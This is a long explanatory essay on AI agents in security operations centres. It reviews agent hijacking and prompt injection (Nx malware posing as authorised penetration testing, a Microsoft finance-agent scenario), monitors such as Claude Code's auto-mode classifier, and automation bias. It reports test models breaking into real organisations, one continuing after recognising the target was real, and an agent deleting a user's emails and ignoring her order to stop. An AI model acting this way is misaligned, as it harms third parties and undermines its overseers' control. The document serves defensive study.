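Attackers' agents can be hijacked too, and may often be more vulnerable than defenders' agents, so supporters of wide deployment could argue that the risk cancels out. A criminal who wants a model that never refuses will probably choose an open-weight one, and the three that Kurakin and colleagues tested resisted almost no attacks. The hospital group can choose a more resistant model. But attackers don't always use open-weight models. GTG-1002, for example, used Claude.

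A hijack does far more harm to the defender than to the attacker. The hospital group's agent may hold credentials for email, staff accounts and hundreds of machines, and whoever hijacks it can use them immediately. An attacker's agent usually holds little that the hospital group wants, apart from credentials the agent has already stolen. If it wastes a night on a fake server, its operator can start another agent.

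With the invented figures from earlier, an attempt costs the criminal $20 and a break-in earns $20,000. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, each break-in costs $2,000. Decoys that stop half of the successful attempts would double that to $4,000, and the criminal would still make $16,000 per break-in. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the criminal only breaks even, and the same decoys would make the attacks unprofitable. But a single hijack of the hospital group's own agent would cost $150,000 if the agent could only read and close alerts, and $5 million if it had an administrator's account. Decoys may drive away attackers with thin margins, but they don't make up for giving a defensive agent too much access.

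A spy who wants one organisation's secrets has more to lose than a criminal with thousands of targets. If the spy's agent uses a canary key, the defenders learn that someone is inside, and perhaps which tools and stolen accounts the intruder has. The agents that broke into Hugging Face collected nearly every credential they could find. A canary key among those credentials might have produced a clearer alert than the weak signals the company had to combine, though somebody would still have had to respond to it.

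Defenders also have fewer options than attackers once they have hijacked an agent. An intruder who hijacks the hospital group's agent can use it for anything its permissions allow. If the hospital group used Mantis's active mode to enter the attacker's machine, that could count as hacking back. *Say Shibboleth* gives this as a reason such methods aren't generally usable. The machine might also belong to an earlier victim of the attacker.

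Testing in advance helps both sides, but it probably helps attackers more because they may know which product the hospital group uses. The group doesn't know which agent will attack it, though it can test its decoys on popular open-weight models. *Say Shibboleth* proposes ways to identify the model and software behind an attack, which might let a defender choose a suitable decoy, but the defender would have to do this during the intrusion.

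Defenders can exploit the weakness of attackers' agents without using agents of their own. A canary key is a false entry in a file, with a rule that raises an alert when someone uses it. An organisation that followed Milanov and Khlaaf's advice and kept AI agents away from untrusted content could still plant such keys throughout its network.

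## Are the failures mostly ordinary mistakes with access and credentials?

Planted text is a new danger, but many security practitioners think agents mostly fail for older reasons. Cynet's *When the Agent Becomes the Attacker* (2026), a commentary from a security software vendor, calls most of the risks "painfully familiar". It lists excessive privilege, credential theft, misplaced trust in suppliers, weak inventories and too little monitoring. If that is right, the hospital group could prevent most of the harm with controls its administrators already understand, even if nobody finds a fix for prompt injection.

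We can roughly test this by asking whether least privilege, short-lived credentials or limits on network access would have stopped each documented case. None of the main cases involves a SOC's own agent, so they are only indirect evidence about defensive agents.

### Tokens stolen from a chat agent

Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, collects sales leads for the businesses that use it. To do this, it connects to their other systems, often Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. It connects using an OAuth token, which lets one program act in another without knowing the user's password. Salesloft held these tokens for many customers in one place.

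Intruders entered Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code, between March and June 2025, according to a company statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then moved into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft did not explain how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, from 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruders exported data from many companies' Salesforce systems and searched it for further credentials, such as passwords and cloud keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the Drift tokens on 20 August. CyberScoop reported that a Google analyst knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, but The Hacker News (2025) reported that only 22 companies had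 confirmed an impact by September. The true number is probably in between, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and others may not have disclosed their losses.

Nobody had to deceive Drift's model. The intruders could have done the same with tokens from an ordinary web form.

Least privilege would have reduced the loss. The intruders could read customers' support cases, where people sometimes leave passwords, and an agent that collects sales leads may not need access to those cases. The intruders also stole tokens for Drift's email connection, but these opened only the mailboxes that customers had specifically connected, a very small number according to Larsen and colleagues.

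Much of the theft might have failed if Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers. Google's list of the intruders' IP addresses includes many exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and Salesforce would have refused requests from those addresses. The intruders might then have sent their requests from inside Drift's cloud environment instead.

The hospital group would be in a similar position to Drift's customers if it bought a triage agent as a cloud service. The vendor might hold tokens for hundreds of hospitals. The group couldn't prevent a break-in at the vendor, but it could decide what its own token allows and which IP addresses may use it.

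### Malware that gave orders to developers' agents

Nx is a free tool for building software, with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025 attackers published altered versions, which stayed available for four hours. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's account of the attack, explains how they did it. An automated check on proposed changes had a flaw that let an outsider run commands. The check could also write to the whole code repository, because the project still used an old GitHub default. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but did not change existing ones. With write access, the attackers started the publishing process and stole the token it used.

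Read-only access would probably have stopped the attackers before they reached the publishing token. Nx no longer keeps such a token. The package registry now accepts releases from the project's publishing process, which proves its identity each time, and a person must approve each release with a second proof of identity. The approval is important because the attackers had run their own script inside the publishing process, so they might have published from there even without a token.

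The altered versions searched developers' machines for passwords and keys and posted them publicly on GitHub. They also looked for the AI tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If they found one, they started it with its approval requests turned off and told it to list files that might be valuable.

The agents added little to the theft. GitGuardian (2025), a company that detects leaked credentials, examined 366 systems where the malware had tried to use an AI tool. The tool had written the requested list on 95 of them (26%). *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that leaked through the AI search. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets, so if Wiz counted both the same way, ordinary code found at least 19 out of 20.

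Limits on access caused almost a quarter of Gemini's searches to fail, because by default it can read only the folder it is working in. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Wiz links refusals to a version of the instructions that presented the search as authorised penetration testing. A few weeks later, the operators of GTG-1002 made a similar claim to Claude and had more success.

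The malware ran under the developer's account and started the tool as the developer would, rather than planting an instruction of the kind that fools a triage agent. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have treated the request as the user's. Confining every AI tool to one project folder would have stopped most of these searches, but not those the malware ran itself.

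A widely quoted CrowdStrike figure seems to cover only the Nx attack, and only among the company's own customers. CrowdStrike's announcement of its 2026 report says that attackers "exploited legitimate GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations". The corresponding passage in the *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) says the company responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious Nx code. The report doesn't say how many of those customers' AI tools followed the malicious code's instructions, and at GitGuardian's rate many would not have.

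### Faulty tools and platforms

Agents often reach their tools through small connecting programs called MCP servers, which follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from November 2024. In the third quarter of 2025, somebody published an MCP server named postmark-mcp, which imitated a genuine one from the email service Postmark. According to CrowdStrike, the imitation forwarded users' emails to an address the attacker controlled.

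Least privilege and short-lived credentials would have helped little here, because the server received the emails as part of its normal work. A rule against installing software from unverified publishers would have prevented this, and organisations have long had such rules for other software.

CrowdStrike also reports that attackers have targeted Langflow, a platform for building agents, since April 2025. They exploited a code injection flaw, then stole credentials and in some cases installed ransomware. Here too, they didn't have to mislead a model. The usual remedies are to patch the platform and keep it off the open internet.

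An experiment that Cynet recounts is harder to classify. Researchers scanned more than 6,200 web domains of defence contractors, large companies and technology vendors for text files that guide AI agents around a site. They found 120 references to software packages or domains that the vendor had never registered. The researchers claimed the names and put test packages there. Within an hour, a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company installed one, and dozens more installations followed over the next few weeks.

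The vendors had made a clerical mistake, and the agents relied on the vendors' documentation, as a hurried person might. A list of approved packages would have blocked the installation regardless of what the agent concluded.

### Tests with an open path to the internet

In 2026, models from four AI companies entered real organisations' systems during tests that involved Irregular, a company that measures models' cyber capabilities. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says the incidents were all one issue and that it told the companies in late July. The companies disclosed their cases separately.

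| Company | Disclosure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A model exploited a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. |
| Meta | 5 August | A model exploited a flaw in another company's service. |
| Google | Last of the four | Irregular attributes the breach to the same issue. |

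Hamit (2026) explains in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that OpenAI's case is separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CBS News, which reported it in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Griffin and Metz identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* and quote Irregular's reply that the incident involved no sandbox escape.

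The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. Claude mostly got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so the affected organisations had made ordinary mistakes too.

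A closed connection would have prevented all of these incidents. Anthropic calls its own cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure of the model to act as its developers intend. It has an interest in that description, because an open connection is easier to fix than a model. But it also published evidence that the models' judgement affected how far each incident went:

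- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four runs. In all four it recognised at some point that the system was real, but it did not stop. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. It put a malicious package online, and 15 real systems ran it.
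- An internal research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

One of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to gain further access. The scanner was doing defensive work much like a code-review agent's, and the company would have lost far less if the scanner had held no credentials.

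Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions about the models from three uncontrolled incidents. Still, the open connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on. A human tester who discovered midway that the target was real would be expected to stop.

### What a tally of causes can prove

| Case | Did an outsider have to mislead a model? | Least privilege | Short-lived credentials | Network limits |
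|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | Smaller loss | Little help if the thief could renew the token | Would have blocked many requests |
| Nx: theft of the publishing token | No | Would probably have stopped it | Would have made the token less useful | Little help |
| Nx: misuse of developers' agents | Yes, though the malware gave its orders openly | Would have stopped most of the AI searches | Would have limited later use of stolen tokens | Little help, since the secrets went to GitHub, which developers need |
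| postmark-mcp | No | Little help | No help | Might have helped, if the server could reach only known addresses |
| Tests involving Irregular | No, but the models misjudged their situation | Little help | No help | Would have stopped them |

These judgements are estimates, since nobody can rerun the incidents. They mostly support Cynet's claim, because in every case at least one ordinary control would have prevented or reduced the harm. But no single control would have been enough for all of them.

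There is less evidence than the number of headlines suggests. Four companies' test incidents come from one fault, and the 90 organisations CrowdStrike cites were affected by a single attack, the Nx attack.

Access is also easy to call excessive once somebody has misused it. Any harmful action requires some access, so a loose definition makes every failure an access failure. A fairer test is whether a competent administrator who knew the agent's task would have refused the access beforehand. That administrator would have closed the test environment's internet connection and given the Nx check read-only access, but would still let a triage agent close alerts, because closing false alarms is its job.

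### How an agent's credentials should work

Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber advises giving each agent its own account, the minimum access it needs and permissions for the task at hand, in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. He would put the restrictions in the systems that the agent connects to and not only in its instructions. For the alert about the radiology clerk, this could work as follows:

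1. The IT staff create an account for the triage agent, which no person or other agent uses, and record who is responsible for it.
2. When the alert arrives, ordinary software asks the hospital group's identity system for a token. The agent's model never handles this request.
3. The identity system issues a token that names the agent, the alert, and the person or rule that assigned the work. The token lets its holder read the clerk's recent sign-ins and change the status of this one alert. It expires after 15 minutes.
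4. Each system that receives the token checks that it is genuine, still valid and sufficient for the requested action. The system then records the request in a log that the agent can't alter.
5. If the staff suspect a hijack, they disable the agent's account, and the identity system issues no more tokens for it.

A separate account for each agent lets staff stop one agent without stopping the others, which OpenAI's staff couldn't do when many agents shared a credential. It also separates each agent's actions from people's in the log.

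The narrow token resembles the capability Hardy proposed for his compiler, since it carries authority for only one job. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) describes a case with no attacker in which a narrower token would have helped. Summer Yue, who heads alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for her approval. Instead, it deleted hundreds of her messages and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop. An agent with read-only access could have made the same suggestions but couldn't have deleted anything.

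The record of who delegated what is most useful when agents pass work to each other. Suppose an analyst asks an orchestrating agent to investigate the clerk's account, and the orchestrator gives the mail search to a second agent. The second agent's token should name the analyst and both agents, and should grant no more access than the orchestrator had. Otherwise the mail system receives only a valid request from a trusted agent, as in the official scenario about the purchasing agent, and nobody can tell whether a person wanted the search.

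Revoking access may not take effect immediately. Some systems verify a token's signature and expiry date but don't check with the identity system whether the token has been revoked. They would accept a stolen token until it expired, even after staff had disabled the account. The delay is at most 15 minutes with a 15-minute token, but could be almost three months with a 90-day token.

### How expiry limits a stolen token

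The Nx attack shows how long stolen tokens can stay useful. GitHub soon removed the public pages that held the stolen secrets, but deleting a copy of a token doesn't cancel it. Wiz checked how many of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked:

| Time | Leaked GitHub tokens still valid |
|---|---|
| Morning of 28 August, over 24 hours after GitHub removed the pages | Almost 90% |
| Evening of 29 August | Almost 80% |
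| After GitHub's mass revocation, by the evening of 30 August | About 5% |

On 28 August the attackers used the valid tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories. They contained 82,901 more secrets, and 11,168 of those were valid. Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories, so the exact number is uncertain, but the second theft was clearly much larger than the first.

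The secrets that GitGuardian examined leaked between 00:32 and 15:36 on 27 August. If GitHub tokens had expired one hour after being issued, any among those secrets would have stopped working by 16:36 that afternoon, before the attackers began targeting the private repositories the next day. With a 24-hour lifetime, tokens issued shortly before the end of the leak would have worked until the following afternoon, and the attackers could have used some of them.

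Limiting the tokens' lifetime to one hour wouldn't have helped against attackers who used them at once. In the fastest theft CrowdStrike describes, the intruder was copying data within about four minutes. Expiry therefore protects best against attackers who collect credentials and use or sell them later.

Software usually renews short-lived tokens automatically so that users don't have to sign in again every hour. This requires a longer-lived credential, such as a refresh token. A thief who takes the refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens. Salesloft had to revoke Drift's refresh tokens along with its access tokens. For the hospital group's agent, the longer-lived credential should stay on a machine that the agent can't reach. The agent can then run all night, and a thief who breaks into its machine gets only a token that expires within minutes.

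Organisations also need to know which credentials they have, because they can't revoke one they have forgotten. GitGuardian observes that developers who find an exposed secret often delete the file and leave the secret valid.

### Whether organisations have these controls

Survey figures on this are weak. Il Foglio cites a report by Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, in which 60% of organisations did not know how to quickly stop an agent that was making mistakes. The article doesn't say how many organisations Kiteworks surveyed or how it chose them, and the company benefits if the number alarms readers.

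The incidents provide better evidence, though only about organisations where something had already gone wrong. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations affected by the Nx attack, and the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of it. Two of the three organisations that Claude entered had not noticed the intrusion when Anthropic first contacted them. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, thinks the real test of visibility is whether staff would catch an agent misbehaving. He told ITPro that having a dashboard and a system full of logs isn't enough.

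### Agents steered within their permissions

Good credentials don't stop an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have. If the triage agent closes the clerk's alert because of the sentence the intruder planted, it still uses a valid token. The identity system can check who is acting and what they may do, but not whether they have a good reason to do it. Separating the component that reads from the one that acts doesn't solve this problem.

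Kaspersky, another security company, similarly says that an agent looks normal to existing monitoring when it works with an employee's permissions and queries an approved service. Its analysis, reported by the Japanese technology site @IT, includes a scenario from Microsoft in which a finance agent uses an outside service to check suppliers' bank details. After the company has approved the service, whoever runs it adds a request for extra data to its description. The agent then starts sending details of unpaid invoices as well, while its user sees the usual answers. A token with narrower permissions could block access to those details, but a finance agent may well need them.

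There are still few confirmed cases of such steering outside the laboratory. CrowdStrike mentions attackers who hid text in a phishing email to confuse an AI email-triage system, but says such techniques have not yet worked consistently at scale. According to @IT, Google found that malicious prompt injections in a large archive of web pages rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though few compromises have been confirmed. Il Foglio reports a loss of about $175,000 in May 2026 from Bankr, an assistant that makes cryptocurrency transactions on command. The attacker sent it a digital collectible that unlocked extra permissions. That case belongs under both headings, because the attacker steered the agent but first had to exploit a permission system that outsiders could change.

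The shortage of cases is weaker evidence than it seems. A thief with a stolen token often sends requests from strange addresses, and a company that loses its customers' data may have to tell them. But when an agent wrongly closes an alert, it looks like an ordinary misjudgement, and the attack goes unnoticed unless someone reopens the alert. Until recently, few organisations had agents that could close alerts, so attackers had little reason to target them.

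Ordinary controls still come first, because they also limit what a hijacked agent can do. With the invented figures from earlier, taking away the triage agent's administrator account cuts the cost of a hijack by 97%. The remaining 3% comes from wrong verdicts, which no access token can prevent. To reduce it, the hospital group needs a person or a separate system to catch them in time.

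## Can people supervise agents that act in seconds?

A person supervising an agent has to catch its wrong verdicts before they do harm. In the earlier example, an agent contained the intrusion on the radiology clerk's laptop in 8 minutes, well within the 30-minute breakout time. If an analyst has to approve the isolation and takes 20 minutes to respond, containment takes 28 minutes and barely succeeds. If the analyst takes 45 minutes, containment comes too late. But if nobody has to approve the isolation, a fooled or mistaken agent can cut off the wrong machine before anyone notices.

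### How carefully people read requests

The best figures on approval come from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests to run commands or change files. Anthropic reported that the figure was 97% by August. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, which suggests that they read occasional plans more carefully than frequent small requests. Losing attention after repeated requests is called approval fatigue. Many users also avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the approval checks off.

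Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the research vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic sells the product that did better, so a careful administrator might well do better than 13.6%. The experiment also suggests that a tired person adds little to a classifier. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. A person who saw only a few difficult requests might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

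### Auto mode's error rates

Auto mode lets Claude read files and edit those in its project without a check, because version control can undo the edits. The classifier judges most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not Claude's explanations or the content Claude has read, so neither can talk it into approving. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower check with written reasoning then reconsiders what the filter flagged. Anthropic published these error rates in March:

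| Check | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most false alarms but also approves some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. "Overeager" means Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by deleting remote copies of code when asked to tidy up. The 17% comes from only 52 cases. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

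Far more dangerous actions may get through in harder cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in which 81% of the dangerous actions got through. Many of these were file edits, which the classifier did not check. This is a second-hand account, and ordinary work has fewer ambiguous requests than the test did.

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. But by 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

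### Analysts who trust the verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Bono measured it in a trial of Microsoft's phishing agent with 108 analysts, 56 of whom saw the agent's verdicts. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono changed some verdicts and added plausible reasons for them. Analysts who read a false "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of those malicious emails, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict.

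Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't spend time on emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it. But the analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails that were marked as cleared. Each analyst's queue contained 20 cleared emails, one of them malicious, so analysts would have to read about 37 cleared emails to catch one attack. That could be worth their time if a missed email lets an intruder into a hospital, though real queues may contain fewer attacks, which would mean more reading for each one caught.

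An agent that closes alerts by itself removes even this chance of correction. In simulations described in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90% of false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had seen evidence of an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that existing software had detected had no open alert left for an analyst to find. The agent in *SIR-Bench* missed only 2.9% of attacks, so results evidently depend heavily on the system and the test.

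For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations. Almost all rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks. One manager expected analysts to skip a review because the model had been right so far, then keep skipping reviews until nobody noticed that the model was making the decisions. A few interviewees admitted they didn't always check a model's output. These are opinions and recollections, not measured error rates, but they describe the same drift as the experiment with paid testers.

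Analysts can keep control when they ask a model for help instead of receiving verdicts from it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a model over ten months. The analysts mostly used it to interpret technical records and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. The paper also cites a study of 50 real incidents in which summaries written by a model alone often left out critical details. A supervisor who reads only such a summary may approve an action that looks reasonable without seeing the evidence against it.

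### One hundred healthy machines

Even a very accurate agent will isolate many healthy machines if real attacks are rare. Suppose a large organisation gets 10,000 alerts a day, each about a different machine, and ten are real. Its agent catches 99% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore isolates 9.9 compromised machines and 99.9 healthy ones on an average day. The probability that an isolated machine is really compromised is

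*(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%*

| False alarms wrongly flagged | Healthy machines isolated per day | Isolations that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 91% |

The model in *Dynamic Reasoning* left about 10% of false alarms open. If it had isolated a machine for each of those, it would belong in the table's top row.

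This problem is much older than language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the software detected every intrusion, wrongly flagging just one harmless record in 100,000 would make about a third of its alarms false. At one in 1,000, about 98% would be false, and Axelsson expected staff to stop responding. An agent would keep acting on every alarm, including the false ones.

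Most interviewees in Thurner and colleagues' study wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This preference is sensible when a false alarm only takes up an analyst's time, but it leads to more outages if the agent isolates machines itself.

Automatic isolation can still be worthwhile at 9%. It brings a net benefit if

*chance the alert is real × loss prevented > chance it is false × cost of a false isolation*

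At 9%, the loss prevented has to be about ten times the cost of a false isolation. Suppose, for illustration, that isolating a ward laptop for an hour costs $100 and cutting off the patient-records server costs $500,000. The agent should then isolate the laptop whenever successful containment would save more than about $1,000, but the server only when it would save more than about $5 million, so one rule shouldn't cover both machines.

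A defender can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes detection useless. A second suspicious event would raise the probability well above 9%, but an intruder who breaks out in five minutes may be gone before that event appears.

### Attackers who provoke containment

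The calculation treats false alarms as accidents, but an attacker can cause them. Suppose the hospital group lets its agent disable any account that someone appears to be attacking. An intruder could then:

1. Collect four hundred staff usernames, for instance from public email addresses.
2. Try several wrong passwords on each account.
3. Wait for the agent to disable all four hundred.

The intruder needs no valid password and no planted text, and the agent correctly judges that somebody is attacking the accounts. Older rules that lock an account after several failed sign-ins have the same weakness. An agent that can also isolate machines makes the problem worse, because an intruder on one laptop could send suspicious traffic to many others and get them isolated too.

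The outage may be the attacker's whole aim or preparation for something else. While the staff restore four hundred accounts, they have less time to look for the intruder. If the outage happens several nights in a row, they may switch off automatic containment. Axelsson mentions similar advice to get past ordinary electronic alarms during the day, when guards are used to false ones.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

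Security software can also cause an outage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its Falcon software, which watches Windows machines for intrusions and has unusually deep access to them. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines couldn't receive the correction because they couldn't start properly, so staff had to repair them by hand.

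Although no AI agent made that mistake, a defensive agent that can change settings on every machine could make a similar one, and withdrawing its instruction might not restore the machines either. CrowdStrike later promised to release such files in stages. If it had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

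### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

Most guidance resolves the dilemma by letting agents take some actions alone and requiring a person for others. In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want human approval for high-impact actions, as CyberScoop reported. In ITPro, Paul Cragg of NormCyber would require it for anything irreversible, including deletions, payments, changes to access and messages to outsiders. The hospital group could sort its own agent's actions by how easily staff can undo them and how many people they affect:

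| Action | How staff undo it | Who is affected | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one ward laptop for an hour | It reconnects automatically | One ward | Agent |
| Disable the radiology clerk's account | An administrator restores it | One employee | Agent |
| Disable an administrator's account | Another administrator restores it, if one is available | Everyone who needs that administrator, perhaps including the responders | Person |
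| Block an address in the firewall for everyone | An administrator removes the rule | The whole group | Person |
| Isolate the patient-records server | Staff reconnect it, but care has already suffered | All wards | Person |
| Delete a suspicious file | Staff need a backup | Anyone who uses the file | Person |

Cragg's list would put disabling the clerk's account under a person's control, because it changes access. One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed disagreed, because an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Waiting until then may be acceptable for a clerk but not for the only doctor on a night shift, so the list has to depend on who uses the account as well as on the action.

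Designers can make more actions reversible. In the test setup of *Shall We Approve?* (2026), software rolls back any command that the approver blocks and sends the agent the reason. This works well for files on one machine, but it can't recover an email that has already been sent or undo an hour in which a hospital ward had no records.

Closing an alert is hard to classify by impact. An analyst can reopen it with one click, but if the alert was real, the intruder has more time to act until someone does. The hospital group could treat closing as a high-impact action when the alert concerns an important machine, though its analysts would then have more to read.

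### Limits on actions the agent takes alone

An action that affects one laptop can shut down a hospital if the agent repeats it two hundred times. The hospital group could limit its agent to, say, five isolations an hour and have ordinary software count them. A limit that also covered accounts would have stopped the agent in the password example after five accounts.

An attacker could use up the limit with five false alarms and then start the real attack. Reaching the limit should therefore trigger an urgent call to a person, not just stop the agent from responding. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode similarly hands control to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Ending the run is safe for a coding task, but in a SOC it could let an intruder continue.

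Automatic expiry limits how long each mistake lasts. With one-hour isolations, the 100 healthy machines in the earlier calculation would lose about 100 hours of use a day in total, and nobody would have to remember to reconnect them. But the ten compromised machines would reconnect too. Hugging Face took more than two days to cut off its intruders, so a one-hour isolation would have expired long before then. The agent could renew an isolation when new evidence appears, with a person deciding after the second hour whether to continue it. Reviewing all 110 isolations for ten minutes each would take over 18 hours of work a day, so the group would still need far fewer false alarms.

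### Stopping the agent and checking its work

Staff also need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation. OpenAI was still developing such tools during the July incident. The hospital group should practise on an ordinary day and measure how long it takes to:

1. Disable the agent's account and end its running tasks, using an administrator account that the agent can't disable.
2. Cancel actions that are waiting to run.
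3. Reverse recent actions from a list that ordinary software keeps.
4. Hand open alerts to people.

A drill can reveal delays that the written procedure leaves out. If systems accept the agent's 15-minute tokens until they expire, an agent that isolates one machine a minute could isolate up to 15 more after staff disable its account. A drill would also show whether the night shift knows who may order the agent stopped. Even when the stop procedure works, someone has to decide to use it, and OpenAI's on-call staff did not in June.

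Staff need an accurate record of the agent's actions to be able to reverse them. Cragg advises logging every action in a store the agent can't alter and never relying on the agent's own account, because an agent sometimes reports success after doing something it shouldn't have.

Checking a sample of the log afterwards is a weak way to find missed attacks. In the calculation with 10,000 alerts, the agent misses one real attack every ten days and closes nearly 9,900 alerts a day. An analyst who rereads 100 of those at random would find a missed attack about once in 1,000 days. Staff can check more efficiently by staging harmless attacks and seeing whether the agent closes the alerts, though these tests only cover attacks that somebody has thought of.

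### What each position would do

Supporters of wide deployment would let agents act at once, with people setting the rules beforehand and examining the results afterwards. The security chiefs interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said the volume of alerts makes automation essential, and one already uses a model to triage pairs of sign-ins from places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time. Anthropic's experiment partly supports this approach, because the classifier did far better than people who had to approve every step. But the experiment tested whether a classifier could recognise dangerous coding commands, so it is weak evidence about whether an agent would isolate the right machine.

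Milanov and Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute reject both options. They argue that approving each action requires an operator to be present all the time, which defeats the purpose of automation. They also cite a review of research on automation bias to argue that such an operator would be unreliable. They propose keeping agents out of these decisions. That avoids mistakes by agents, but analysts make mistakes too. In Bono's trial, analysts without an agent missed 18% of the malicious emails that the agent had correctly identified and wrongly flagged about 35% of the harmless ones that it had correctly cleared. People working alone would also be too slow to respond to many of the breakouts in the earlier examples.

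Supporters of the middle position would use the sorted list and set limits and expiry times on whatever the agent does alone. They can hope that people who receive three important requests a day will read them, unlike people who receive a hundred. The higher rejection rate for Claude's plans weakly supports this, but it comes from programmers choosing how to build something, not from analysts deciding whether to cut off a server. The official guidance includes no data on how often agents isolate healthy machines in a working SOC, or how quickly and accurately people answer the remaining requests.

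The hospital group could measure some of this before giving its agent any power to act. For a month, the agent would record which machines it would have isolated, while analysts handled the alerts as usual without seeing its choices. The staff could then count the healthy machines on its list and decide how many interruptions the wards could tolerate. This trial probably wouldn't show what happens when an attacker tries to provoke the agent, so the staff would have to stage that attack themselves.
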